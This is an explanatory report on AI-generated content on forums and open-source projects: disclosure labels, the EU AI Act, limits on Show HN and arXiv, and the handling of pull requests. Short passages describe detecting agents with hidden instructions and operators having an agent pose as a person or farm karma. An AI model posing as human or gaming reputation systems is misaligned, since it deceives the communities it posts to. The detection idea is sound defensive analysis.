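### Disclosure on Steam and itch.io

Game stores have more experience with disclosure by authors. Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, has required developers since January 2024 to state whether a game includes AI-generated content, and it shows their description on the game's store page. In January 2026, Valve clarified that the requirement covers content that players see or hear, not tools that only make development more efficient. Buyers can therefore learn about generated pictures or voices from a Steam disclosure, but if a game has no disclosure, they can't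 assume that a person wrote the code.

Itch.io is a smaller site where independent developers publish games, as well as packs of art and sound for other developers. In November 2024 it introduced its own question about AI use. It turns the answers into tags, including separate ones for graphics, sound, text and code, and a "No AI" tag for those who used none. Visitors can browse by these tags, which can keep a work out of the list they see, whereas Steam's paragraph informs someone who is already looking at a game.

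Ichiro Lambe of Totally Human Media counted 7,818 Steam titles with an AI disclosure in July 2025. About 7% of all Steam titles had one, as did about 20% of those released that year. Steam's form covered more than vibe coding, and even one generated background picture required a disclosure. The count also leaves out any titles whose developers used AI without disclosing it.

### What half-kept rules do to unlabelled posts

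Suppose that a share m of a site's posts is machine-generated and that authors label a share c of those. Labelled posts then make up mc of the total, which leaves 1 − mc without a label. Among them are the generated posts whose authors kept quiet, which make up m(1 − c) of the total. So:

machine-generated share of unlabelled posts = m(1 − c) / (1 − mc)

If 40 of 100 posts are generated and authors label half of those, a filter that hides labeled posts removes 20. The reader then sees half as many generated posts, but they still make up 20 of the remaining 80, or 25%.

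| Share of generated posts that authors label | Unlabelled posts that are generated, if 5% of all posts are | Unlabelled posts that are generated, if 40% of all posts are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 25% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 11.8% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

Readers can mostly trust that an unlabeled post wasn't generated if the site has few generated posts, even when compliance with labeling is poor. Where generated posts are common, as they may be on Show HN, nearly everyone has to comply before readers can trust this.

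A count of labels can't show how many people comply, because it depends on both how common generated material is and how often people disclose it. Of new Steam games, 20% have a disclosure. If only half of the developers who should disclose did so, 40% of new games would contain generated material, including a quarter of the games without a disclosure. If 80% did so, 25% of new games would contain generated material, including only about 6% of those without a disclosure.

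Filtering works less well when readers wrongly label human posts as generated, as Lobsters members are said to do. In the example with 40 generated posts and 60 human ones, if readers also mislabel 12 of the human posts, the filter hides 32 posts, more than a third of them human. Generated posts make up 29% of those left, because the filter has removed human posts but not the dishonest authors' posts.

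### Why authors leave the label off

Some posters would leave off a label in good faith because they don't know they need one. In 2026 dang told a member that several of the member's posts had been classified as AI-generated, though he admitted that nobody could be sure. In most of the similar cases he had traced, the person was using something like a grammar checker, didn't think of it as AI editing, and didn't know that it left signs of a language model in the text.

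Others fear the stigma that dang described. As an invented example, suppose a project loses 30% of its upvotes if it is labeled. If it isn't labeled, there is a one-in-five chance that readers will find out, in which case it loses all its upvotes. Hiding the AI use therefore loses 20% on average, so an author who cares only about votes will hide it. A site could change this by catching twice as many people, which would raise the average loss from hiding to 40%. It could also reduce the penalty for honesty, as the Haskell forum intends. If labeled projects lost only 10% of their votes, authors would do better to disclose, even though most people who hid their AI use would not be caught.

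Readers don't seem to rate generated text lower when they aren't told it is generated, judging by the Reddit votes that La Cava and colleagues compared. An author who adds a label may therefore lose votes that the post would have kept without it.

Members of programming sites disagree about how many people lie about using AI. gwern wrote in the Show HN thread that people were already falsely claiming their projects weren't vibe-coded. The Ziggit moderator who opposed mandatory disclosure said the forum hadn't seen a problem with dishonesty. Both may be right, since Show HN offers far more publicity than a forum for one programming language. A Hacker News member called mghackerlady said that people often show vibe-coded projects on Reddit without disclosing it. Readers nearly always notice within minutes, according to mghackerlady, who couldn't have counted the projects that nobody noticed.

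### What experiments show about labels

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use at work affects trust. People who disclosed it were trusted less in every kind of work tested. Students' trust in a professor who had used AI for grading fell by about 16%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by about 20%. Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use. Authors who are likely to be found out should therefore disclose, but others still have a reason to stay silent.

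Part of the penalty comes from what readers think a label means. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even if it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third of the effect of labelling a headline false. People had assumed that AI wrote the whole article without supervision. Forums therefore have good reason to distinguish AI-assisted work from generated work. A single label would make someone who used a model to fix one bug look like someone who never read the code.

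A label may still have little influence on whether readers accept an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that the author was an AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. Labels on the persuasive comments in the Zurich experiment would have let members of r/changemyview decide not to answer a machine, but they might not have made the comments less persuasive to members who kept reading.

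These experiments used professional work, headlines and policy messages, so the effects could differ in size on a forum. A forum reader with hundreds of posts to choose from can skip a labelled one, whereas a participant in an experiment has to read what appears on the screen.

Labelling some posts may lead readers to trust unlabelled ones too much. The clearest evidence comes from research on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked people which headlines they would share. Without any warnings, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers put warnings on some of the false headlines, people were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without a warning. People apparently took a missing warning to mean that somebody had checked the headline. A forum could have the same problem if members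 learn to expect labels on generated posts.

### Labelling human work instead

In the same experiment, when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, people were willing to share only 26.9% of the false headlines that had no mark. People no longer took a missing mark as a sign that a headline was true, because both true and false headlines could be marked. This supports the case for a reverse label, which marks work that a person made.

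In February 2026, a member called tomxor suggested letting makers on Show HN add "[NOAI]" to their titles, with readers flagging anyone who used it falsely. tomxor thought a label for AI would be too easy to leave off. Putting "[NOAI]" on a generated project is a plain lie, so moderators can punish it more readily than a missing disclosure, which may be an oversight.

On the site with 40 generated and 60 human posts, if half the authors of human posts use the reverse label and a tenth of the authors of generated posts falsely claim it, 34 posts carry the label and 4 of them, or 12%, are generated. This is better than the 25% among unlabelled posts when half the authors who use AI disclose it. But a reader who opens only the labelled posts misses 30 human ones. The tenth is also a guess, and if the label attracts readers, more people will lie to get it.

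Other members objected. embedding-shape was 90% sure people would argue about whether the label was correct rather than about the project. easton didn't mind if someone had used AI to fix a bug in a good program, and thought effort was the better test. tomxor found it ironic to make people put "AI" in the title of work that involved none, and wondered about "[HUMAN]" instead. Ziggit members made similar suggestions in *Ziggit and Large Language Models*, including a "handmade" tag with a note of any exceptions, such as a few generated tests.

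A site can also reserve a whole section for human work, as the programmers' community Handmade Network did with its project showcase in September 2026. Handmade Network's *A new AI policy* (2026) explains that visitors should be confident that a person made everything in the showcase. Handmade Network acknowledges that people can make high-quality software with AI and that the rule will exclude some good projects. Its other rules are less strict, so people who use AI can still belong to the community. As with any reverse label, visitors' confidence depends on members telling the truth.

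### What the law requires

European law puts most of the duties on companies that make AI systems and organisations that publish with them, not on forums. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

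Whoever develops an AI system and supplies it under their own name (the "provider") must design it so that people who interact with it directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. This rule seems to cover an agent that replies to forum members. But the duty concerns the agent's design, and someone who runs the agent might tell it to pose as a person.

Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* explains that a 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The duty has therefore applied to most chatbots for only a few days. Text in circulation before August doesn't need a mark, according to Cobalt. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what a person wrote are exempt.

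If the marks survive copying, forums could eventually use them to label pasted chatbot answers without asking the author. This would work less well for short comments. The marks would also be little help in enforcing the Hacker News rule against AI editing, since the tools that make light edits don't have to add them.

The duty to tell readers openly is much narrower. It falls on deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system, and covers deepfakes and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the Commission defines such matters broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments open to public debate. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* adds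 that the review must be substantive and include fact-checking, and that the public must be able to identify who is responsible.

Someone using AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity isn't a deployer. Applied to a forum, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| What appears on the forum | Who has a duty under Article 50? |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist pastes in a chatbot's answer | The chatbot's provider must have marked the text, but the hobbyist needn't disclose anything |
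| A company posts an unchecked generated article about the safety of a medicine | The provider must have marked the text, and the company must disclose that AI generated it |
| The company posts the same article after a named editor has checked the facts | Only the provider |
| A developer shows a vibe-coded program | The developer needn't tell readers that a model wrote the code |
| An agent replies to members | The agent's provider must have designed it so that people know it is AI |

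The forum has no duty in any of these cases if it only hosts what other people post. The Commission strongly encourages sites to preserve existing marks, but doesn't require sites to look for them or show them to readers. A company that plants generated praise for a knife may also fall outside the disclosure rule, because an advertisement disguised as a member's opinion isn't clearly text meant to inform the public. EU consumer law separately bans fake reviews, whether a person or a model wrote them.

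Since 2019, California law has forbidden using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law doesn't cover a bot that only discusses programming languages, and it places no duty on the sites where bots post.

Since September 2025, China has required platforms to check uploads for marks left by AI tools and show readers one of three labels. A post is labelled "generated" if it has such a mark, "possibly generated" if its author declares AI use, and "suspected" if it only looks generated to the platform. The labels at least show readers how strong the evidence is. Forums elsewhere could adopt the same labels and let readers hide posts in the first two groups while still seeing suspected ones.

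## Can limits on posting protect project pages without shutting out newcomers?

Labels and bans only work if somebody knows how a project was made, but limits on who may post and how often work without that knowledge. They can save readers and maintainers a lot of work, but they burden newcomers most. Limiting how often each person may post also does little when most people post only once.

### Why projects differ from comments

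A generated comment seldom gives readers anything they couldn't get by asking a chatbot themselves, but a generated program may do a job that no other program does. People can also test a program without knowing who wrote it. They can check a file converter, for example, by converting a file and looking at the result. But a quick trial won't reveal every security hole or show whether anyone will maintain the program next year.

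In March 2026, dang gave four reasons for not excluding generated projects from Show HN: some are good, there is nothing wrong with more people being able to create and share things, it is foolish to fight the future, and there is no obvious way to exclude such projects.

The member acedTrex saw a lot wrong with sharing things that took very little skill or effort, and dang answered that this did not describe all of the projects. grayhatter said the value of Show HN had come from the work and attention someone put into a project, and rarely from the project itself. grayhatter was willing to give attention only to people who had invested a lot of their own time. Replying to the point about fighting the future, grayhatter said that electric cars may be the future, but that's no reason for a group that loves rebuilding classic hot rods to welcome them.

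The hot-rod comparison depends on people coming to Show HN to admire workmanship, and jgraham doubted that they agree on this. On art forums, most people think the skill behind a picture is part of its value, so a ban on AI is at least easy to justify. The most common view on Hacker News, according to jgraham, is that the value of software is what it does. Members who want a useful tool will therefore judge a project differently from those who want to talk to someone who has thought hard about a problem.

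dang's point that there is no obvious way to exclude generated projects is the hardest to answer. Even a site that values effort can't observe it, so it has to ask for something that usually comes with effort, such as a history on the site, a good explanation or another member's approval.

### How Hacker News restricted new accounts

Hacker News chose to require some history on the site before an account could post to Show HN. In early March, a member's request to restrict new accounts from posting drew more than 600 upvotes, and dang discussed throttling Show HN in the replies, according to Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts*. Later that month, in *I am not able to post in ShowHN*, KhushaliT asked what was wrong, and another member explained that new accounts could not use the section at the time.

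A newcomer who tries to post a Show HN sees a notice instead. It says that the limit is temporary and that too many of these posts have been arriving, largely from people who don't know Hacker News well yet. It also says that newcomers are welcome but should become good contributors first, and it links to the guidelines. In *Can anyone point me to a ShowHN first post policy documentation?*, members quoted the notice to upwindchange, who had spent almost a year on a program that lets an AI model operate a web browser. One member offered to post the project for upwindchange.

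The moderators don't publish how much history an account needs, because they expect promoters to add the requirement to their checklists. Secrecy makes the rule harder to game, but honest newcomers can't tell how long to wait. Members advised people to email the moderators, which works only while few people do it. On 28 March, dang added a note to his tips for Show HN posts saying that the moderators could no longer answer emails about the subject because there were far too many.

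Some of the people affected know the site well. mparas, a longtime reader of Hacker News, opened an account to ask for feedback on a project and found the submission blocked. Someone, apparently a moderator, replied that there was no blanket ban and that any bar was low. The same person conceded that the rule was not great for genuine readers who had never posted, and that the moderators had no better idea for those cases.

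In early June, cskilbeck complained in *We're temporarily restricting Show HNs because of an influx* of spending 20 minutes writing a post before seeing the notice. Showing the notice before people start writing would fix that problem with almost no effort. Another member suggested submitting the link as an ordinary story, which avoids the restriction but doesn't reduce the total number of submissions.

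The restriction seems to have slowed the rise in posts but not ended it. After the March dip that Krebs charted, the August count of 4,199 posts a month was about an eighth below January's but still well above the 2025 average. The drop may understate the restriction's effect, since the number of posts had been rising quickly and might have kept rising. But part of the drop may be due to people submitting projects as ordinary stories.

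Hacker News doesn't appear to have announced an end to the restriction. It may still have been in force in December, but the last known case of a newcomer encountering it was in June.

### What a higher bar would lose

In February, a member called peishang had suggested closing Show HN to new accounts and to those with only one point of karma. As a counterexample, dang pointed to a post that had been on the front page for hours, in which a new user shared the second version of AsteroidOS, a free operating system for smartwatches. Someone can spend years on an operating system without joining Hacker News, so an account's age doesn't show how much work went into a project. The restriction that followed could have blocked the same post, depending on how much history it required.

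ModernMech wanted to go further and admit only members who can downvote, which takes 501 karma. An agent could collect that much by posting agreeable comments, while a reader who seldom comments might need years. anonymous908213 saw these drawbacks and expected people to farm karma and trade accounts, but still thought the threshold would have the quickest effect. saghm doubted that many people would pay to show a free project. saghm is probably right about hobbyists but not about companies, which already buy old Reddit accounts to plant recommendations.

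A karma requirement also makes it harder for people to protect their privacy by posting from a new account. parpfish used a fresh account for each project that would reveal a real name, to keep it separate from years of pseudonymous comments. jedberg thought that people who weren't proud enough of a project to attach their usual name perhaps shouldn't post it. anonymous908213 replied that pride had nothing to do with it, because a permanent link between someone's projects and political comments could become dangerous if the government changed. abcd_f proposed letting people join several accounts into a group and counting their combined karma. This would solve parpfish's problem if the site kept the links secret, but members would have to trust the site to do that.

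### Who would review the projects?

A review queue could let newcomers in if their projects are good enough. In February, dang floated a version in which experienced members would help newcomers make their posts more interesting before everyone saw them. Under maxbond's more detailed plan, people whose projects got too few approvals could read the reviewers' comments, improve the project and try again the next week. maxbond also wanted to let people with little karma review projects, because many of the best comments come from old accounts that hardly ever post.

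The queue would serve a sincere newcomer far better than the present notice by offering advice and a second chance. A careless submitter would lose little, because submitting would still be free and the reviewers would do the work. gwern predicted that the queue would fail "unless you have millions of dollars to spare", arguing that nobody wants to spend skilled labour improving someone's promotion of a generated project that everyone will forget within a day, and that the growing number of submissions would soon exhaust the few who did.

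A rough calculation supports gwern's figure. If three reviewers each spent ten minutes on every one of January's 4,800 projects, the work would take 2,400 hours a month, or about 15 people working full time, and would cost $1.44 million a year at $50 an hour. If one reviewer could reject four-fifths of the projects in a minute each, and only the rest needed all three reviews, the total would fall to about 544 hours a month. Split among a hundred volunteers, that is about five and a half hours each, which is possible but a lot to ask of people who came to the site to read.

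Smaller tasks might attract more people. abcd_f suggested occasionally putting a new project on a random member's front page and asking for a vote as a community service. Twenty votes on each of 4,800 projects would take 96,000 votes a month, or about 3,200 a day. Makers couldn't easily get friends to vote, because the site would pick the voters. But a member glancing at a project would mostly judge its web page and description.

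password4321 proposed finding the members whose early upvotes had most often gone to projects that later did well, and then hiring one of them. This would make better use of scarce time than asking everyone, but it would concentrate a lot of influence in one person's taste.

### Publishing the prompts instead of the code

Another approach is to change what people must submit. In February, dang expected to require makers of generated projects to share their prompts, unless he heard strong reasons not to. He compared the prompts to source code, which a programmer writes, and the generated program to object code, which a machine produces from the source. If makers share only the generated program, readers have less to discuss.

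Members soon gave reasons not to ask for prompts. selridge described a project with 175,000 lines of code, which would involve thousands of prompts to hundreds of agents, some of which passed their output to others. For another project, selridge linked to a conversation with nine prompts and estimated that it was one of about a dozen on one small issue. Some conversations produced no code but changed selridge's mind about what to build. selridge argued that asking for all of this was like asking for a record of everything two engineers had said while working together. dang called this a good reframing and could see why the demand might be too onerous.

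btrettel, a former patent examiner, thought a messy record could still be useful. Examiners at the US patent office had to file logs of their searches, often hundreds of queries for one application. Software generated most of each log, and btrettel had learned good queries by reading other examiners' logs. Tools that save conversations automatically would reduce the burden in the same way. One such tool attaches a cleaned-up conversation to each saved change in a project, in a place where people see it only if they look. That helps a reader who already finds the project interesting, but someone choosing among 150 new projects a day won't read the logs. They can also contain passwords or private remarks, so a careful maker would have to check them before publishing.

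gwern's answer was to distil the record. A programmer's finished code doesn't include every keystroke or conversation behind it either, so makers could publish a single master prompt with documentation, from which a model could build a similar program. Show HN would accept only prompts, documentation and tests for projects that people had not mostly written themselves. If people lied, the site could require somebody else to run the prompts and check that the result worked as advertised. gwern thought that being unable to write such a summary would cast doubt on the quality of the project.

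adampunk objected that this would be a different and much harder project than the one the maker wanted to show. If the code had needed many rounds of testing and correction, there might be no single prompt that reproduced it. The nearest existing practice is the specification for HTML, the language of web pages, which lets separate teams build compatible browsers. Even there, jgraham noted, the teams also need shared tests, keep finding ambiguities, and often look at each other's code.

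The requirement would suit small programs better than large ones. A maker with a clear idea could probably write a good page about it, and readers could judge the idea without opening the code. But a careless maker could have an agent write the specification from the finished code. A successful rebuild would then show that the specification was accurate, but not that any person had thought about it. Somebody would also have to pay for the rebuild and test the result, so the requirement has the same labour problem as the review queue.

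### An explanation in the maker's own words

tptacek's suggestion was simpler: start by excluding projects whose description is generated or that have no explanation written by a person. dang already advises makers to tell the story of how they came to work on the project and what is different about it, since this tends to start a good discussion. In March he added that they should write this text by hand, without using a model even to tidy it up. He said that the moderators use language models heavily themselves, but that generated wording was causing a backlash on the site.

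Writing a few honest paragraphs might take the maker half an hour and save every reader some time. It can also improve what people submit. The member Lerc had held back a project because the account of how it came about wasn't finished, and thought the project would interest fewer people without it. Lerc proposed a separate section, "Creations", for things people just want to show, leaving Show HN for projects with something to explain.

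The requirement is harder on people who don't write English well, and a careless maker can get around it by asking a model for a backstory. Moderators couldn't enforce it strictly, because detectors are unreliable on short texts and human readers are even less reliable, but they could still ask the maker a question in the thread. The user embedding-shape noticed that some people post a project and never answer any comments, treating the site as one item on a launch checklist. A rule that makers must reply to the first few questions would be easy to check, although it would also catch people who posted just before going to bed.

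Some bad posts may come from misunderstanding. codingdave thought many newcomers read "Show HN" as "here is something I want people to see", when it means something people can try, and suggested adding a short explanation to the submission form. Reading it would take a sincere newcomer a minute, but it wouldn't affect people who know the rules and ignore them.

A project's development history could also be evidence of effort. evrenesat proposed more scrutiny for code finished within days. But hgs3 develops projects privately for years and then publishes everything as a single change, and saghm pointed out that people can fake the dates. Cnops looked at projects with long histories and no upvotes, and found some really cool and others not compelling at all. The age and contributor minimums on r/opensource have similar problems.

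### What happened when arXiv capped submissions

The clearest test of quotas has been on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, usually before journal review. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and moderators restricted people who went well above it. Monthly submissions then rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

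On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while the site improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. Since 2024, arXiv had also allowed each submitter no more than three papers in progress at once.

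Counting rejected papers toward the monthly limit is sensible, because each bad paper uses up half of a careless submitter's allowance and so gives them a reason to be selective. However, an honest author loses the same amount when moderators wrongly reject a paper.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October. That was 4.4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by just under 3% a month on average, a rate that would have given about 41,500 in October. The cap therefore didn't visibly reduce the total, but a single month can't show that it had no effect, because submissions vary with the academic year and might have risen further without it.

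Co-authors can evade a cap by taking turns submitting, which telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do. Even if nobody evades it, a cap may not reduce the total number of submissions. Suppose, as an invented example, 1,000 people submit papers in a month.

| Papers per person | People | Papers without a cap | Papers with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
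| 3 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,340 | 1,150 |

The cap removes 190 papers, or 14%, all from 50 people. If AI also leads another 190 people to submit one paper each, the total returns to 1,340 and the moderators have as much to read as before. The cap may still be worthwhile because it spreads their time more fairly, with the 20 most prolific people accounting for 3% of the papers instead of 15%.

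A quota of one project a week, which maxbond proposed, would probably help Show HN even less. A person could still post four a month, and the newcomers behind the influx may have only one project each. If 4,800 people each posted once, the quota wouldn't block any of their posts. It would mainly stop an agent from posting several projects a day under one account.

arXiv had already tried a limit on newcomers. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January, an established author in the same field has had to endorse them, a change meant to reduce fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Submissions nevertheless reached a record in September. Endorsement stops strangers and the cap stops the most prolific, but neither affects an established author who used to submit one paper a year and now submits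 one every month.

### Charging money or work

People can't avoid a per-post fee by opening more accounts. Steam has charged developers $100 per game since 2017 and returns it once the game earns $1,000. Even a small fee may be too much for someone giving away a free program, while a company seeking customers would hardly notice it, so a fee alone tends to keep out the wrong people.

A refundable deposit would work better. Suppose a maker pays $5 and gets it back if reviewers approve the project. If they approve 90% of careful projects and 10% of careless ones, a careful maker loses an average of 50 cents per project and a careless one loses $4.50. Someone who had an agent submit 100 careless projects would lose about $450. The forfeited deposits could help pay reviewers, though $5 covers only six minutes of review at $50 an hour. Some newcomers cannot pay online, and others would not want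 to link a payment to a pseudonym, so the site would need a free alternative.

A site could instead require people to do some work before they post. One developer is building a directory in which makers must rank five other projects before they can post their own. Reviewing would then increase in step with submissions, so 4,800 submissions would bring 24,000 rankings, or five for each project, and 9,600 would bring 48,000. But makers can rank at random to save time, or have an agent do the ranking. The site could check for this by including a few projects that its moderators had already judged.

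### The flood of bug reports at curl

Software maintainers face a harder version of the problem, because they have to act on what people send. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026. The share of useful reports had fallen from 15% to 5%, according to *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026).

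Stenberg also complained that many people who reported flaws argued at length that their finding was critical but wouldn't write a fix or help improve curl. Ending the payments removed the reason to send reports in bulk for quick money. It also took a reward away from careful researchers, though those who care about curl or their reputation may keep reporting flaws without it.

By April, Stenberg said the worthless reports had largely given way to a great many ordinary ones, often very good, that took hours of every day to handle. Better models are an obvious explanation, and the end of the payments may have helped, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. The maintainers were still overloaded. Filtering for quality doesn't help when there are more good reports than volunteers can handle, and a project can't safely ignore a real security flaw.

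### Who may open a pull request

Geerling, who manages more than 300 open-source projects, has also seen an increase in poor generated pull requests, though he gives no count. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the maintainers have already given access. An older setting can temporarily limit activity to previous contributors or block accounts less than a day old.

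Turning off pull requests stops all unwanted ones, but it also blocks strangers who only want to submit a fix for a bug they found. Moving to a mailing list would lose the same people, as lelanthran observed on Hacker News, because signing up takes longer than many small fixes. The matplotlib maintainers took a gentler approach and reserved some easy tasks for human newcomers, but this works only if agents and their operators respect the reservation.

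A small hurdle can sometimes sort contributors by how much they care. n_e described a project that closes any pull request sent to the wrong branch (line of development). The contribution guide explains which branch to use, and most people who send poor generated changes never come back after the first closure. A serious newcomer loses a few minutes. But an agent may follow written instructions more reliably than a person does, and veyh suggested using this to detect agents by hiding a request for a certain phrase that only a model is likely to notice and obey. This would work until people running agents heard of it, and it would wrongly catch the most careful human readers.

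Vouch, a free system that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, relies on people instead. Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, argues that the effort of understanding a project used to keep most bad contributions away. Under Vouch, a maintainer adds a newcomer's name to a public list, typically after the newcomer introduces themselves and explains what they want to change. Software can then automatically close pull requests from anyone who isn't on the list. Maintainers can also block someone by denouncing them, and a project can trust other projects' lists.

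A newcomer has to write an introduction and wait, but needs no karma, money or year-old account. The maintainer reads a short note before deciding whether to read any code, which saves the most time when a careless contributor has sent a thousand lines. The note is easy to generate, so maintainers may have to read many plausible introductions. Sharing lists between projects would reduce that work, because someone trusted by one project could contribute to another without a new introduction. It would also spread mistakes, such as an unfair denunciation.

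People can also earn trust in bad faith. In 2024, developers discovered that a contributor to xz, a widely used compression tool, had done more than two years of useful work before planting a hidden way into other people's computers. A system like Vouch would have approved that person. Such a system can reduce careless contributions, but projects still have to review code from people they trust.

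### How often maintainers accept agents' work

Projects that kept out every agent would also lose some useful code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with the coding agent Claude Code across 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of similar human-written ones. They merged slightly more than half of the accepted Claude Code pull requests without changes.

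Those figures probably overstate how well a stranger's agent would do, because the pull requests came from people who openly credited the tool, many of whom may already have known the project. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) used a much larger collection, with more than 456,000 pull requests by five agents, and also found that maintainers accepted agents' work less often than people's. The agents' changes also tended to be simpler. One developer used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as they had in the previous three years.

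Acceptance also depends on the task. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Ehsani and colleagues studied about 33,000 pull requests by agents and found that maintainers most often accepted changes to documentation, automated tests and build settings. They least often accepted bug fixes and changes meant to make programs faster. The rejected changes tended to be larger, touch more files and fail the project's automatic checks. Some duplicated others' work or added unwanted features.

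A project can apply some of these findings without knowing who wrote the code. It can require a change to pass the automatic tests before a person reviews it, limit the size of a first contribution, and ask people to get agreement on a new feature before they build it. These rules create little extra work for a careful newcomer. An agent can meet the first two without human help, so those two would improve the quality of submissions more than they would reduce the number.

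Maintainers may be unable to keep up with pull requests even if they accept most of them. Suppose a project receives 20 human pull requests a week and rejects 9% of them, or about two. If it instead receives 100 from agents and rejects 16%, it accepts far more changes, but its maintainers have five times as many to review and 16 to reject. Agents could help with the reviewing, although Geerling would not run unreviewed AI code in anything where a failure could cause harm. Automated review also gives maintainers another report to read, so it would help only if it were reliable enough for them to skip some of their own reviewing.
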